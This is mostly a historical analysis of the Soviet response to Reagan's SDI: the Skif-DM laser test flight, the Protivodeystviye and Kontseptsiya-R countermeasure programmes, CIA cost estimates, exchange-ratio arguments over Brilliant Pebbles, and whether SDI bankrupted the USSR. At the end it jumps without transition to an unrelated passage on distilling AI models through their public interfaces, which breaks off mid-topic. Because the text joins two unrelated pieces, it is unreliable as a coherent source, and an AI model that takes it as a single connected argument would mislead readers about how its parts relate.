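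Soviet engineers found all this easier to imagine because they had drawn up similar weapons. The Energia design bureau, which belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, had designed several armed space stations, including one for striking targets on the ground. The ministry's main research institute promoted the view that SDI was offensive, and part of the general staff was receptive. Nikolai Chervov, an officer who was convinced, headed the department that helped prepare arms control documents. Sagdeev and Kokoshin's working group played down the shield, but even its published report had a chapter on attacks on ground targets, which added to the alarm about the lasers. Some theories in Moscow were much wilder. Day and Kennedy, in *Barbarian in space*, quote Westwick on one in which a single laser kills the whole Politburo as it stands outside on May Day.

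American experts disagreed about the danger. In 1985 two analysts at the consultancy R&D Associates, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers strong enough for missile defence could burn down a city in minutes. Three physicists who briefed the State Department in March 1986 thought lasers were inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. They concluded that space-strike weapons were possible but much less effective than the nuclear weapons both countries already had. This seems right as strategy, since a government with thousands of nuclear warheads has little use for starting fires with an orbiting laser that clouds can block. But the argument was about what the United States would want to do, and Gorbachev had already written to Reagan that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions.

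In March 1986 Gorbachev himself asked his advisers whether they should perhaps be less afraid of SDI, and said they had to overcome their obsession with it. The papers that officials prepared for him that autumn were not much help. One of them, which Holloway published, compared the two countries' work on missile defence. It rated them about level in ground-based defences but put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, because its optics, small computers and other components were poorer. The paper predicted that no one would deploy a full-scale space-based defence until after 2010, and noted that Soviet information about some American weapons might be exaggerated. Its comparison of future weapons relied mainly on official commissions such as Velikhov's.

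Holloway found little technical criticism of SDI in these papers. Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had not paid enough attention to its American critics, including Garwin, who had taught Velikhov's group a great deal. Gorbachev could learn from the comparison that his country was losing the competition with the United States, but little about whether competing was worthwhile. Velikhov remembered the mood among the professionals as even worse. In his memoirs, quoted by Yonas in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he writes that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would have weapons in space by 1990.

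### The flight of Skif-DM

Skif, an orbiting laser weapon meant to destroy satellites, was one of the arms industry's highest priorities, but by 1984 its designers still had no laser fit for use in space. In August of that year the ministry ordered a demonstration craft with a gas laser of about one megawatt, which engineers had developed for an aircraft. Day and Kennedy say the laser was originally meant to shoot down reconnaissance balloons. Podvig found no direct evidence that the order was a reaction to SDI, though he thinks Reagan's programme made it easier for the ministry to lobby for such projects.

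A gas laser is difficult to put on a spacecraft because its turbogenerators have heavy moving parts, its turret swings, and it has to vent hot gas, all of which push the craft while it aims at a distant satellite. The engineers planned to reduce the push from the exhaust by sending it through deflectors, which they called "trousers". By 1985 they knew they would need several launches to test all this. The first, in 1987, would test the basic spacecraft, and the laser would follow in 1988.

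The July 1985 decisions upset this schedule. The ministry wanted to launch its new Energia rocket in 1986, but the rocket's intended cargo, the Buran shuttle, was late. The rocket's designers considered launching an inert model of Skif. According to a Russian space encyclopedia that Day and Kennedy draw on, the minister, Oleg Baklanov, then visited the design bureau and said that an empty shell would be undignified for a space power like the USSR. He wanted something that would work in orbit for a week, but a week later the bureau learned that he now wanted it to work for a month.

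The result was Skif-DM, a craft 37 metres long that weighed about 80 tonnes. It carried a radar, a weak aiming laser, inflatable targets to release and track, and gas for testing the exhaust, but no main laser. The designers chose xenon and krypton because American intelligence would have recognised carbon dioxide as laser gas. More than 70 firms worked on Skif at one point, and many used the same staff who were building Buran. Podvig attributes the hurry to the arms industry's need to show that it could build complex systems in space, which would help justify the rest of its programme.

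The launch slipped to 1987, partly because workers had to turn a test stand into a launch pad. By then a Soviet laser test would have been embarrassing, because Gorbachev and Reagan had fallen out over testing missile defences in space at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. In February 1987, by Podvig's account, the commission in charge of the flight cancelled the target tracking and the gas experiment. Day and Kennedy report a Politburo order in January, and their sources disagree on whether it banned every experiment or only some. Engineers did not carry out a later instruction to remove several of the targets, because they thought it too dangerous to work on a fuelled rocket.

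Gorbachev travelled to the Baikonur launch site in May. According to Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, Gorbachev told the launch crew there would be no launch and lectured them on the evils of space weapons, but changed his mind after Baklanov's team briefed him that evening. Podvig records only that the Politburo approved the launch at the last moment.

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had insisted that the Americans keep SDI in the laboratory. Yonas also suggests that Gorbachev's greatest fear there was this Soviet launch and the arms race it might start. This is a guess about Gorbachev's motives, and the launch was still seven months away at the time of the summit. But Podvig (2013) makes a similar, more cautious argument that Gorbachev hoped American limits on SDI would help him restrain his own arms industry.

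On the night of 15 May 1987 the Energia rocket worked as planned. Skif-DM then had to turn round before it could push itself into orbit, because its engines were at its leading end. A software error kept it turning for two full revolutions, and it stopped with its nose towards the Earth. The engines fired and drove it back into the atmosphere, where it broke up over the Pacific. The Soviet news agency reported the loss of a dummy satellite.

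The failure probably spared Gorbachev a diplomatic setback, because he was campaigning against weapons in space. It also gave opponents of the project a reason to end it. By September all work on the next craft had stopped, though nobody seems to have issued a formal order. Soviet ministries usually let a project's money and political support run out rather than cancel it outright. Podvig also found no evidence that work on the other beam weapons in SK-1000 continued after 1987.

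D-20 also lost momentum that year. Under the programme, the military had set technically unrealistic requirements for missile defences, and in new estimates, systems such as Moscow's A-135 had a much smaller role than their supporters had promised in 1985. The A-135 survived because it was legal under the ABM Treaty and already under construction.

### A request two days after Reykjavik

Before leaving for Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that his main aim was to prevent a new stage in the arms race. In notes that Holloway quotes, he warned that the country would otherwise be drawn into a race "beyond our strength". At the summit on 11 and 12 October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. But Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory, and they parted without an agreement.

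The Politburo met again on 14 October. According to the working notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, Gorbachev said the Americans were mistaken to expect military superiority from SDI, because they did not know what the Soviet response would be. He asked his colleagues to pay special attention to that response. He ruled out cuts in defence spending and insisted on "only the package", which meant that Moscow would accept deep missile cuts only if they came with limits on SDI. Two members, Yegor Ligachev and Lev Zaikov, said a separate agreement on medium-range missiles had attracted them at first, but both now supported the package.

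That day the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence what missile forces the country should have if the two sides agreed on reductions. It also asked the ministry and the arms industry for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures against a layered American defence, especially the part in space. The two requests were closely connected, because countermeasures become more important as the number of missiles falls. A force of several thousand warheads can lose most of them to a shield and still destroy a country, but a force half that size has less to spare.

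A January 1987 memo in Kataev's papers covers this problem in four scenarios. In the worst, the United States withdraws from every treaty after both sides have cut their forces by half. If Soviet missiles could still get through in that case, reductions were safe even if Washington could not be trusted.

### The two countermeasure programmes

The ministries presented their plans in July 1987 to the Defence Council, a small group of leaders responsible for military policy, and the government approved them shortly afterwards. The first, *Protivodeystviye* ("Counteraction"), approved on 8 August, was meant to help missiles survive and penetrate a defence. The second, *Kontseptsiya-R* ("Concept R"), was meant to destroy the defence's satellites.

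Some of the main projects in both programmes dated from 1984 or before, and Protivodeystviye seems to have grown out of SP-2000, an earlier plan to modernise Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers. The Politburo's request gave this scattered work coordination and priority.

The two ministries that had managed the matching programme also managed its successor, which must have made the change easier. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran Protivodeystviye, and the Ministry of Radio Industry ran Kontseptsiya-R. Countermeasures gave the ministries less to build than a space shield would have, but they still required new missiles and interceptors, and some design bureaus benefited directly. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the only missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, won approval in February 1987 for Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere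 for most of its flight. The bureau presented Albatros as another way to defeat the American shield. Podvig describes the project as the bureau's way of getting a missile of its own.

The public Committee and its American colleagues had been discussing most of the measures in Protivodeystviye for years. Engineers were to develop faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, spinning missiles, better decoys and manoeuvring warheads. The programme also included plans to protect missiles in their silos from an American attack. Engineers considered moving some missiles among many shelters, or building new silos 500 to 1,000 metres apart instead of the usual 6 to 10 kilometres. Mozyr, a close-range missile defence taken from the matching programme, would guard them. It had replaced or absorbed Sambo in D-20.

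The *modular missile* was a more original idea. An ordinary heavy missile such as the SS-18 has a large first stage and a single second stage, so a hit at any point in the boost phase destroys all its warheads. Soviet designers proposed replacing the second stage with eight smaller ones on the SS-18, and with five to ten on the lighter SS-24. When the first stage burned out, the small stages would separate and continue under their own power, presumably each with a share of the warheads. With the SS-18, the defence would then face eight targets instead of one, still in the boost phase, and each hit would destroy only about an eighth of the warheads.

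Suppose, for illustration, that 100 missiles are in flight, their second stages burn for 100 seconds, and a laser needs 2 seconds to destroy each target. Against ordinary missiles, the defence needs 100 × 2 ÷ 100 = 2 lasers within range. Modular missiles would present 800 targets, so the defence would need 800 × 2 ÷ 100 = 16. The modular design gives no protection while the first stage is burning, so it works best with a fast first stage or against a defence that needs time to detect a launch and react.

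Krebs's objection about weight applies here, since eight sets of engines, casings and guidance systems would normally weigh more than one. By the project's own estimates, the missile would lose no significant carrying capacity and would be much more likely to penetrate the defence, but nobody built a modular missile to check these estimates. Kataev kept a poster showing how the missile would fare against interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers.

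Kontseptsiya-R brought together the Radio Industry ministry's anti-satellite weapons. IS-MU improved on the interceptor that the Soviet Union had deployed in the 1970s. Amulet would give the Moscow missile defence a non-nuclear interceptor that could also reach satellites in low orbits. Kontakt was a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would fire at satellites up to 600 kilometres high. The ministry also added its early-warning satellites and space-tracking network, much as the makers of SK-1000 had added theirs.

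The labels "symmetric" and "asymmetric" fit Kontakt only loosely, because it began as a symmetric response to a different American programme and later became part of the asymmetric response to SDI. The government ordered it in November 1984, two weeks after the second test of an American anti-satellite weapon of the same kind, and its makers justified it with the old argument that the Soviet Union needed whatever the United States had.

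Podvig stresses that most of the countermeasures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. This was an advantage over the 1985 programme, which had depended on lasers that did not exist. It also allowed the Soviet Union to wait. None of the missile projects was a crash programme, and most were to deliver only preliminary designs or findings by the end of the decade.

### What flew and what survived

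None of the Protivodeystviye measures reached the missiles in service. They were contingency plans in case the two sides failed to agree on reductions or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The armed forces were also partway through a missile replacement cycle that had begun around 1983, so any new feature would have had to wait for the next generation, in about the mid-1990s. That was probably early enough, since Soviet experts did not expect a shield until after 2000.

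By 1990 competition for money had ended most of the expensive and exotic projects. Three of the anti-SDI weapons, Albatros, Naryad-V and IS-MU, had reached flight tests.

| Project | What it was | Programme | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser in orbit | SK-1000 | Test craft lost in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| A-135 | Missile defence of Moscow | D-20 | Experimental service from December 1989; interceptors in place by 1992 |
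| Modular missile | Missile with several second stages | Protivodeystviye | Never went beyond a study |
| Albatros | Missile with a gliding warhead | Protivodeystviye | Missile cancelled in September 1989; glider flew twice in 1990 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors on SS-19 missiles | SK-1000 | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| IS-MU | Improved anti-satellite interceptor | Kontseptsiya-R | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
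| Kontakt, Amulet | Anti-satellite weapons on a fighter and in the Moscow system | Kontseptsiya-R | Still active in 1990; probably ended soon after the Soviet collapse |
| Kaskad, Kamin | Interceptors and mines in orbit | SK-1000 | Still active in 1990; probably ended soon after the Soviet collapse |

The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end IS-MU, hoping to strengthen the Soviet position in arms talks. The arms industry replied that the country would need the weapon against SDI's satellites, or could at least use it as leverage in the talks, and it won the argument. Naryad-V was more capable and could reach satellites at any height up to geostationary orbit, where communications satellites operate. Because it used ordinary missile silos, planners at one point discussed a force of 100 interceptors. Its upper stage later served as a booster for space launches.

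The most lasting products of the Soviet response were new offensive weapons that came out of Albatros. When the government dropped the original missile in 1989, it ordered a simpler single-warhead missile, called Universal, from two design bureaus. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology completed it as the Topol-M. Russia put the first two into silos in 1997 and deployed the first regiment on mobile launchers in 2006. Work on the gliding vehicle continued separately. Russia tested it again in February 2004, long after SDI had ended, and presented it as an answer to the missile defences that the United States was then building. In his 2017 study, Podvig expected the vehicle to enter service after 2018.

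### Separating SDI from the missile talks

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev gave up the package he had insisted on after Reykjavik and announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate separately on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), such as the Soviet SS-20s and the American Pershing II missiles in Europe. The decision did not mean that he had accepted SDI. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* records that when the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov explained the decision to Nitze that day, he said Moscow also wanted to move quickly on long-range missiles and space weapons.

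Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty at their Washington summit in December 1987. Gorbachev told Reagan there that SDI was a waste of money and would not work, but that Reagan could go ahead and deploy it. Podvig dates the summit to September, evidently by mistake, since Rowny, an American arms control adviser, recalled that it took place five weeks after late October.

Podvig attributes the change to the countermeasures. He argues that having a detailed and affordable plan to defeat the shield gave the leadership the confidence to reduce its missiles whatever the Americans did in space. This fits well with Gorbachev's relaxed tone in December and the Politburo's decision to ask about reductions and countermeasures on the same day. But Podvig quotes no Soviet leader who gave this reason. His explanation also fits poorly with the timing of the separation of the INF talks, which Gorbachev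 announced more than five months before the government approved Protivodeystviye. Gorbachev may have seen early results by then, since the January memo already discussed specific countermeasures. Podvig himself writes in his 2013 article that the leaders had the cost estimates by the summer.

A more dramatic account credits Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. At a conference in Moscow the following February, with Gorbachev in the audience, Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet refusal to reduce missiles without limits on it. Gorbachev separated the INF talks later that month. Westwick calls this story mythology. Sakharov had been back for only a few weeks and had not worked on nuclear weapons since 1968.

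Sakharov may well have helped persuade Gorbachev to give up the package, but others were making the same argument. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a visit that month by prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, who told Soviet officials that progress was impossible unless each subject was negotiated separately. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum on the visit on 25 February.

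The most direct evidence of Gorbachev's reasons comes from notes of the Politburo's discussion on 26 February, also published by the National Security Archive. They show him thinking mainly about politics. He believed that Reagan was playing for time so that SDI could advance, while making Moscow look like the obstacle to an agreement. He said that untying the package would make the biggest impression on world opinion.

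The INF missiles were also the easiest part of the package to give up. Removing the SS-20s did not weaken the long-range force that deterred the United States, so a Soviet leader could have agreed to it even without countermeasures to a missile shield. In return, the Soviet Union would be rid of the Pershing IIs, which its leaders feared so much that they had the A-135 designed to intercept up to 35 of them.

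START, the negotiation on long-range missiles, is a better test of Podvig's argument because it would cut the Soviet weapons that had to get through the shield. Moscow kept START tied to SDI until 1989, two years after it had approved the countermeasures. Even on INF, Rowny remembered Soviet negotiators trying to extract concessions on SDI in the autumn of 1987. At the Moscow summit of May 1988, Gorbachev was still objecting that SDI could lead to weapons that strike the Earth from space. The countermeasures did not address that fear, since spinning missiles and better decoys cannot protect a city from a laser. By 1989 the American programme had shrunk and had moved from beam weapons to small interceptors, which could not attack the ground.

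Westwick adds that Gorbachev first had to gain control of his own government. Until early 1986 he was trying to appease the military and the security services. He replaced much of the Defence Ministry's leadership in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in September 1988. The approved countermeasures probably helped him in the meantime, because generals who said that SDI made reductions too dangerous now had to explain why their own plans to counter it would fail. But the countermeasures did not end the internal dispute. When the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally uncoupled START from SDI in 1989, he acted without the approval of the five agency heads who usually decided Soviet arms control positions, among them the defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission.

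## What the Soviet counters would have cost

For years Soviet officials said publicly that countermeasures to SDI would be cheap. Their favourite figure, 1 or 2 per cent of the cost of the American system, came from the 1983 study by Velikhov's Committee. Officials were still using it in March 1987, when Major General Ivan Anureyev published a list of ways to defeat the shield. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officer Details Ways to Defeat SDI*, Anureyev claimed only that neutralising the American weapons would cost far less than SDI, while other officials had put the cost at 1 or 2 per cent.

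### Two Soviet percentages

The public claim of 1 or 2 per cent depends on the price of SDI, which nobody knew. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985), by the defence consultant Francis Hoeber, dismissed the much-quoted price of a trillion dollars as "pulled out of the air". Hoeber cited estimates of $60 to $100 billion for a first system that would protect missile silos and attack missiles in the boost phase. If SDI cost a trillion dollars, 1 or 2 per cent would be $10 to $20 billion, but if it cost $60 billion, that would be only about $1 billion.

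A second low figure comes from an official Soviet estimate reported by Podvig. Kontseptsiya-R, the anti-satellite programme of 1987, would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20, the ground-based part of the 1985 matching programme, and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000, the space part. If both percentages are right, SK-1000 was more than five times as expensive as D-20.

The internal estimate of "less than 1 per cent" measures something different from the public claim, so it does not confirm it. The public claim was about the cost of a whole set of countermeasures relative to a finished American shield, while the internal estimate was about the cost of one group of Soviet projects relative to two Soviet research and development programmes. The estimate leaves out Protivodeystviye, the programme to help missiles get through, for which Podvig gives no cost. SK-1000 is a poor basis for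 comparison because so much of it had little to do with missile defence. D-20 is a better one because most of it was missile defence, and 5 per cent of D-20 is still a small sum.

Neither percentage includes what the United States would have had to spend to restore its protection, so neither is a cost-exchange ratio. Podvig also warns that cost estimates for Soviet military programmes are "very unreliable", because nobody knows how comparable the figures for different programmes or periods are. The internal estimate is probably good evidence that Soviet planners considered Kontseptsiya-R the cheap option, but weak evidence of how much less it would have cost.

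### The CIA's estimates

The CIA published *Soviet SDI Response Options* in November 1987, three months after Moscow approved Protivodeystviye. The agency had seen no sign that the Soviet Union was buying weapons to counter SDI, so it estimated the cost of what Moscow might buy. Its analysts estimated the cost of each part of a weapon in dollars, converted it into 1982 rubles at a rate specific to that type of equipment, and allowed for factories becoming more efficient with practice. For missiles and bombers, they assumed that existing factories would produce as many as they could over ten years.

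| Response | What Moscow would get | Cost (billion 1982 rubles) | Spending expected even without SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More missiles | A force of three missile types with about 11,500 warheads | 73 | About 36 |
| Bombers and cruise missiles | 320 bombers, their tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 | About 14 |
| Anti-satellite interceptors | A few hundred, with radars | Under 10 | Not given |
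| Anti-satellite interceptors | Up to 1,200, with radars | About 25 | Not given |
| Space mines | 60 | About 6 | Not given |
| Nationwide ground-based defence | 3,200 interceptors, with radars | About 50 | Not given |

The totals for missiles and bombers overstate the cost of answering SDI, because Moscow would have bought many of these weapons anyway. The extra cost was about 37 billion rubles for the missiles and 19 billion for the bombers. Even so, 73 billion rubles was about 65 per cent more than the Soviet missile forces had spent on all their equipment between 1977 and 1986.

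Attacking the satellites would have been much cheaper. The cheapest option was to convert 200 SS-20 missiles into anti-satellite weapons, for about 3 billion rubles including the necessary radars. But a month after the CIA's paper, Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s. The analysts estimated the cost of a space mine by adding a homing sensor, a small nuclear warhead and a launch to the price of a Soviet communications satellite. Each mine would have cost about 100 million rubles, so mines made sense only against a few very important satellites.

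The ground-based network for a Soviet missile shield would alone have cost more than Moscow had spent on equipment for all its air and missile defences in the previous ten years. The CIA could not put a price on a space-based system, but it estimated that launching one as heavy as the American system could have raised spending on Energia rockets in the 1990s from 23 billion rubles to about 40 billion, not including the cost of the weapons.

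An asymmetric response was not always much cheaper than a symmetric one. Building as many missiles as possible would have cost more than the ground-based shield, or about a quarter less if one counts only the extra missiles. The large savings would have come from attacking satellites.

The CIA did not judge whether any of these forces would work, and said its figures could not show which option was the most cost-effective. The figures also exclude research and development, and the control network that a large anti-satellite force would need. More importantly, the analysts put no price on most of the measures the Soviet scientists had in mind, such as spinning missiles, coatings and decoys. They thought faster-burning engines would be costly but gave no figure. Their estimates are therefore useful for judging whether Moscow could cheaply outbuild, avoid or shoot down a shield, but much less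 useful for judging whether it could cheaply modify its missiles. Modifying missiles would also have interfered with building more of them, because factories could reach maximum output only if they stopped changing the design.

The agency expected Moscow to combine several responses. A limited package might include 200 more SS-24-class missiles, some missiles of another type, 50 bombers, 200 anti-satellite interceptors and 30 space mines. It would cost less than 35 billion rubles and affect the economy only modestly. A broad response, with advanced countermeasures and more Soviet defences, could cost well over 100 billion rubles and would probably force Moscow to spend a larger share of national output on the military.

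The CIA assumed that the Soviet economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and that the military would keep its 15 per cent share of output. On those assumptions, Moscow would have about 185 billion rubles over the decade for countering SDI if it froze all other military spending, or about 40 billion if that other spending grew by 2 per cent a year. Only the limited package would fit within the 40 billion. If other military spending grew faster than 2.5 per cent a year, nothing would be left. The CIA's growth assumption was itself hopeful, since it depended on Gorbachev's reforms making the economy more productive.

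Some of the technology Moscow needed was scarce no matter how much it spent. American estimates suggested that a full missile defence would require several million lines of code, while the largest Soviet military programs had a few hundred thousand. Advanced countermeasures would also use the microelectronics and automated machinery that Gorbachev wanted for civilian industry. The CIA concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the sacrifices required for anything beyond "a quite limited response". It judged political pressure and arms control talks to be by far the cheapest way to counter SDI.

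### What it would cost to shoot down Brilliant Pebbles

A cost-exchange ratio also requires the American costs. *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990) calculated both sides' costs for a contest between anti-satellite weapons and Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small satellites in low orbit, each carrying one rocket that would find and ram a rising missile on its own. Brilliant Pebbles had replaced the huge laser stations of the early 1980s as the most promising design for the space layer. Roger Speed worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but the paper gave his own views.

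Speed imagined that the Soviets would attack these satellites from the ground with small non-nuclear rockets. Such a rocket only has to reach the satellite's height at the right moment, while the satellite's launcher also has to give the satellite enough sideways speed to stay in orbit. For an orbit at 500 kilometres, the launcher must be capable of 9.7 kilometres per second, compared with 3.5 for the attacking rocket. The attacking rocket can therefore weigh about a seventh as much for the same payload.

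He estimated that a satellite would cost about $2 million, including about $670,000 to launch its 100 pounds at $6,700 a pound. He estimated the attacker's costs at $50,000 for the rocket, $100,000 for its guidance and $100,000 for the homing warhead, then doubled the total to $500,000 to be cautious.

In a general war, the Soviets would need to destroy only the satellites close enough to attack their missiles. Speed assumed that these made up a tenth of the fleet. The United States would therefore have paid for ten satellites for every one the Soviets had to hit:

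exchange ratio = satellite cost ÷ (share in range × interceptor cost) = 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 40

If the satellites had to stop missiles before they began releasing warheads, only 1 or 2 per cent might be in range, and the ratio could rise to between 200 and 400. In a war of attrition, the Soviets would shoot satellites down in peacetime and the United States would keep replacing them. The share of satellites in range would then not affect the calculation, and the ratio would be 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Speed thought attrition much more likely than a general war, so 4 to 1 is probably the more useful of his two main results.

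Both results assume every shot hits and the satellites have no defences. If only half the shots hit, the ratios fall to 20 and 2. Speed also had to price Soviet rockets as if Americans had built them, because prices in a planned economy did not reliably reflect costs.

The price of the interceptor is the most doubtful assumption. By the CIA's figures, Soviet interceptors cost between 15 and 23 million rubles each, including radars. Rubles from 1982 do not convert neatly into 1990 dollars, but these weapons clearly cost more than the assumed half million dollars. They were large rockets with nuclear warheads, and American intelligence thought that Moscow could not deploy an effective non-nuclear version before the mid-1990s. If an interceptor cost $15 million, Speed's formula would still give the attacker a slight advantage in a general war, at 1.3 to 1. In a war of attrition, the ratio would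 be 0.13 to 1, and the Soviets would spend over seven times as much as the Americans. The advantage in attrition therefore depended on a small, accurate weapon that the Soviet Union did not yet have.

Speed then considered how the satellites might defend themselves. They could dodge, but Soviet radars could probably follow them and redirect the interceptor. They could carry small defensive rockets, but these would need sensors about as good as those on the satellites' main weapons and would cost nearly as much.

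Decoys were more promising. If a satellite released 45 one-pound decoys when attacked, and the Soviets had to shoot at all of them, a general war would become an even exchange. Launching enough decoys for 10,000 satellites would cost a little over $3 billion, a modest addition to a fleet worth about $20 billion. But at an even exchange the Soviets would still destroy every satellite in range. To save half of those satellites when both sides spent equally, each satellite would need about 110 decoys. If the decoys weighed a kilogram each, saving 70 per cent would take 2,800 per satellite.

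The Soviets could also avoid shooting at the decoys. Speed suggested that they send up a dummy interceptor for less than $100,000, wait for the satellite to release its decoys, and watch until they could tell which object was real. They could then shoot down the satellite days or even years later. This would work well in peacetime, when the attacker is in no hurry. Speed concluded that none of the defences was clearly worth its cost, but said a more detailed study might reverse that conclusion.

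### The case that technology favoured the defence

Hoeber had argued in 1985 that such ratios were out of date. He accepted that missile defence may have been at a cost disadvantage in the late 1960s, but thought that cheap electronics had since changed the balance. A basic computing element had cost about $10 in the late 1950s and cost two thousandths of a cent by 1985. A $3,000 personal computer could do roughly the work of a mainframe that had cost $5 million in the mid-1960s. A defence benefits greatly from cheaper computing because it has to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target. Missiles were a mature technology and had less to gain. Hoeber estimated that engineers had already achieved 97 per cent of the possible improvement in missile accuracy.

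He was probably right that missiles had less to gain, but the Soviets did not have to rely on missiles alone. The interceptor in Speed's calculation is a small rocket with a sensor and a computer, so cheaper electronics would lower its cost too. Hoeber argued that anti-satellite rockets would resemble ballistic missiles as they rose, so the shield could shoot them down just as easily. That is a reasonable answer for a large rocket, but Speed's interceptor weighed about 800 pounds, and he doubted that a satellite would always detect its launch.

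Hoeber also expected launches to become cheaper. In 1990, the lowest launch price Speed could hope for was $1,500 a pound. That depended on a future rocket, and the US Air Force had just ordered an end to its design work. At that price, a satellite would have cost about $1.4 million and the ratios would have been 28 and 2.8, which would have helped the defence but not enough to reverse the result.

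His own estimates were for a Soviet attempt to overwhelm the shield. If a defence stopped 90 per cent of warheads, he wrote, the Soviets would need eight to ten warheads per target to be highly confident of destroying it. That suggested they would have to spend 15 to 20 times as much as the defender. If the defence stopped only half, they would need about three warheads per target and would still have to spend at least six times as much.

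The number of warheads is, if anything, too low. With a 90 per cent defence, the chance that at least one of ten warheads gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, which is not high confidence. Hoeber's conversion of warheads into costs is much weaker. His ratios are each about twice the number of warheads, so he seems to have assumed that a warhead costs about twice as much as the defence of a target, but he did not explain why. He also assumed that the defence would keep stopping 90 per cent of warheads while the Soviets tried to blind it, fool it or shoot it down.

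His case is stronger for missile silos. He cited an estimate that short-range defences for the entire American force of Minuteman III missiles would cost $3 to $5 billion and force the Soviets to use four warheads on each silo instead of two. The defenders could leave some silos unprotected and concentrate on the rest, since they needed only enough missiles to retaliate. Such a system would also avoid the cost of putting weapons in orbit, where most of them are out of range at any moment. Hoeber and Speed could therefore both be right, since defending silos could be cheap even if a defence in space were ruinously expensive. However, Reagan had promised much more than protection for silos.

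The United States never deployed SDI, so nobody could settle the argument by seeing how Soviet countermeasures performed against it. The exchange ratios on both sides compare the expected prices of weapons that mostly did not exist.

### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

According to a popular account of the end of the Cold War, SDI confronted Moscow with a technological race it could not afford, forcing it to make concessions and eventually accept defeat. Podvig names the writers Peter Schweizer, Andrew Busch and Grover Norquist as proponents of this view. The crudest version is that the Soviet Union ruined itself by trying to keep up.

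Podvig replies that Moscow spent very little in response to SDI that it would not have spent anyway. The 1985 package looked as large as the American programme, but its most expensive projects predated SDI and needed no additional funding. Most of the other projects existed only as plans, and those that went further were among the cheapest. He accepts that military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but finds no evidence that SDI made it substantially heavier.

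Podvig distrusts Soviet cost figures, so he judges the size of the effort mainly by what the Soviets built and flew. This method could miss a large increase in laboratory research, which leaves little hardware behind. The CIA heard of increases in funding. One source claimed to have received six times as much money for SDI-related work as in 1984. According to another report, funding for "space defense" research rose fivefold in 1984 while total funding for science and technology stayed the same, so the extra money must have come from other research. The CIA could not estimate the total spent on the response, but it noted that research usually requires far less labour and material than production. By late 1987, it had found no major new weapons purchases in response to SDI. Soviet papers and American intelligence therefore both count against the idea that the response bankrupted the country.

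There is better evidence for a more careful version of the claim, that Moscow feared the cost of a race on which it had so far spent little. Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo before Reykjavik suggests this fear, and the CIA cited Soviet statements that advanced defences would be prohibitively expensive on top of new missiles. However, Arbatov, the Kremlin's adviser on the United States, said in November 1985 that the country could finance its own space-based defence with difficulty, but without economic ruin.

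Podvig found that shifting resources to the civilian economy did not become a prominent subject in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. This is good, though not conclusive, evidence that cost was not the reason for those decisions, because his main source is Kataev's papers and Gorbachev may well have worried about money before Kataev's department did.

Fear of the cost could also lead to a cheaper response instead of concessions. In *Possible Soviet Responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a study for the US Air Force, Lewis (1986) discussed how Moscow might defeat an American attempt to impose costs on it. The options included refusing to compete and using asymmetric alternatives, and Moscow chose the latter in 1987.

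## Distillation: copying a model through its public interface

AI companies sell their models' answers, and a competitor can save those answers and train its own model on them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government accused Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale. At ordinary prices, the answers described in Anthropic's first accusation would have cost about half a million dollars, less than 1 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. It is much harder to establish how good a model trained on such answers can be.

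### Three uses for another company's model

Engineers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model they want to improve the *student*. The student normally has considerable ability before distillation, because its developer has already put it through *pretraining*, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text. Distillation mostly happens during *post-training*, the later stage that improves a model's performance on particular tasks.

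The simplest method is supervised training on saved answers. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to produce answers like the ones that remain. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small academic case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method attracted teams short of computing power because they could pay for a difficult answer once and train on it many times.

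Many recent models write out a long series of intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, before they answer. Answers are more useful for training a student model when they include these traces. In mathematics, for example, a student model trained only on final answers gets the correct numbers without the steps used to reach them.

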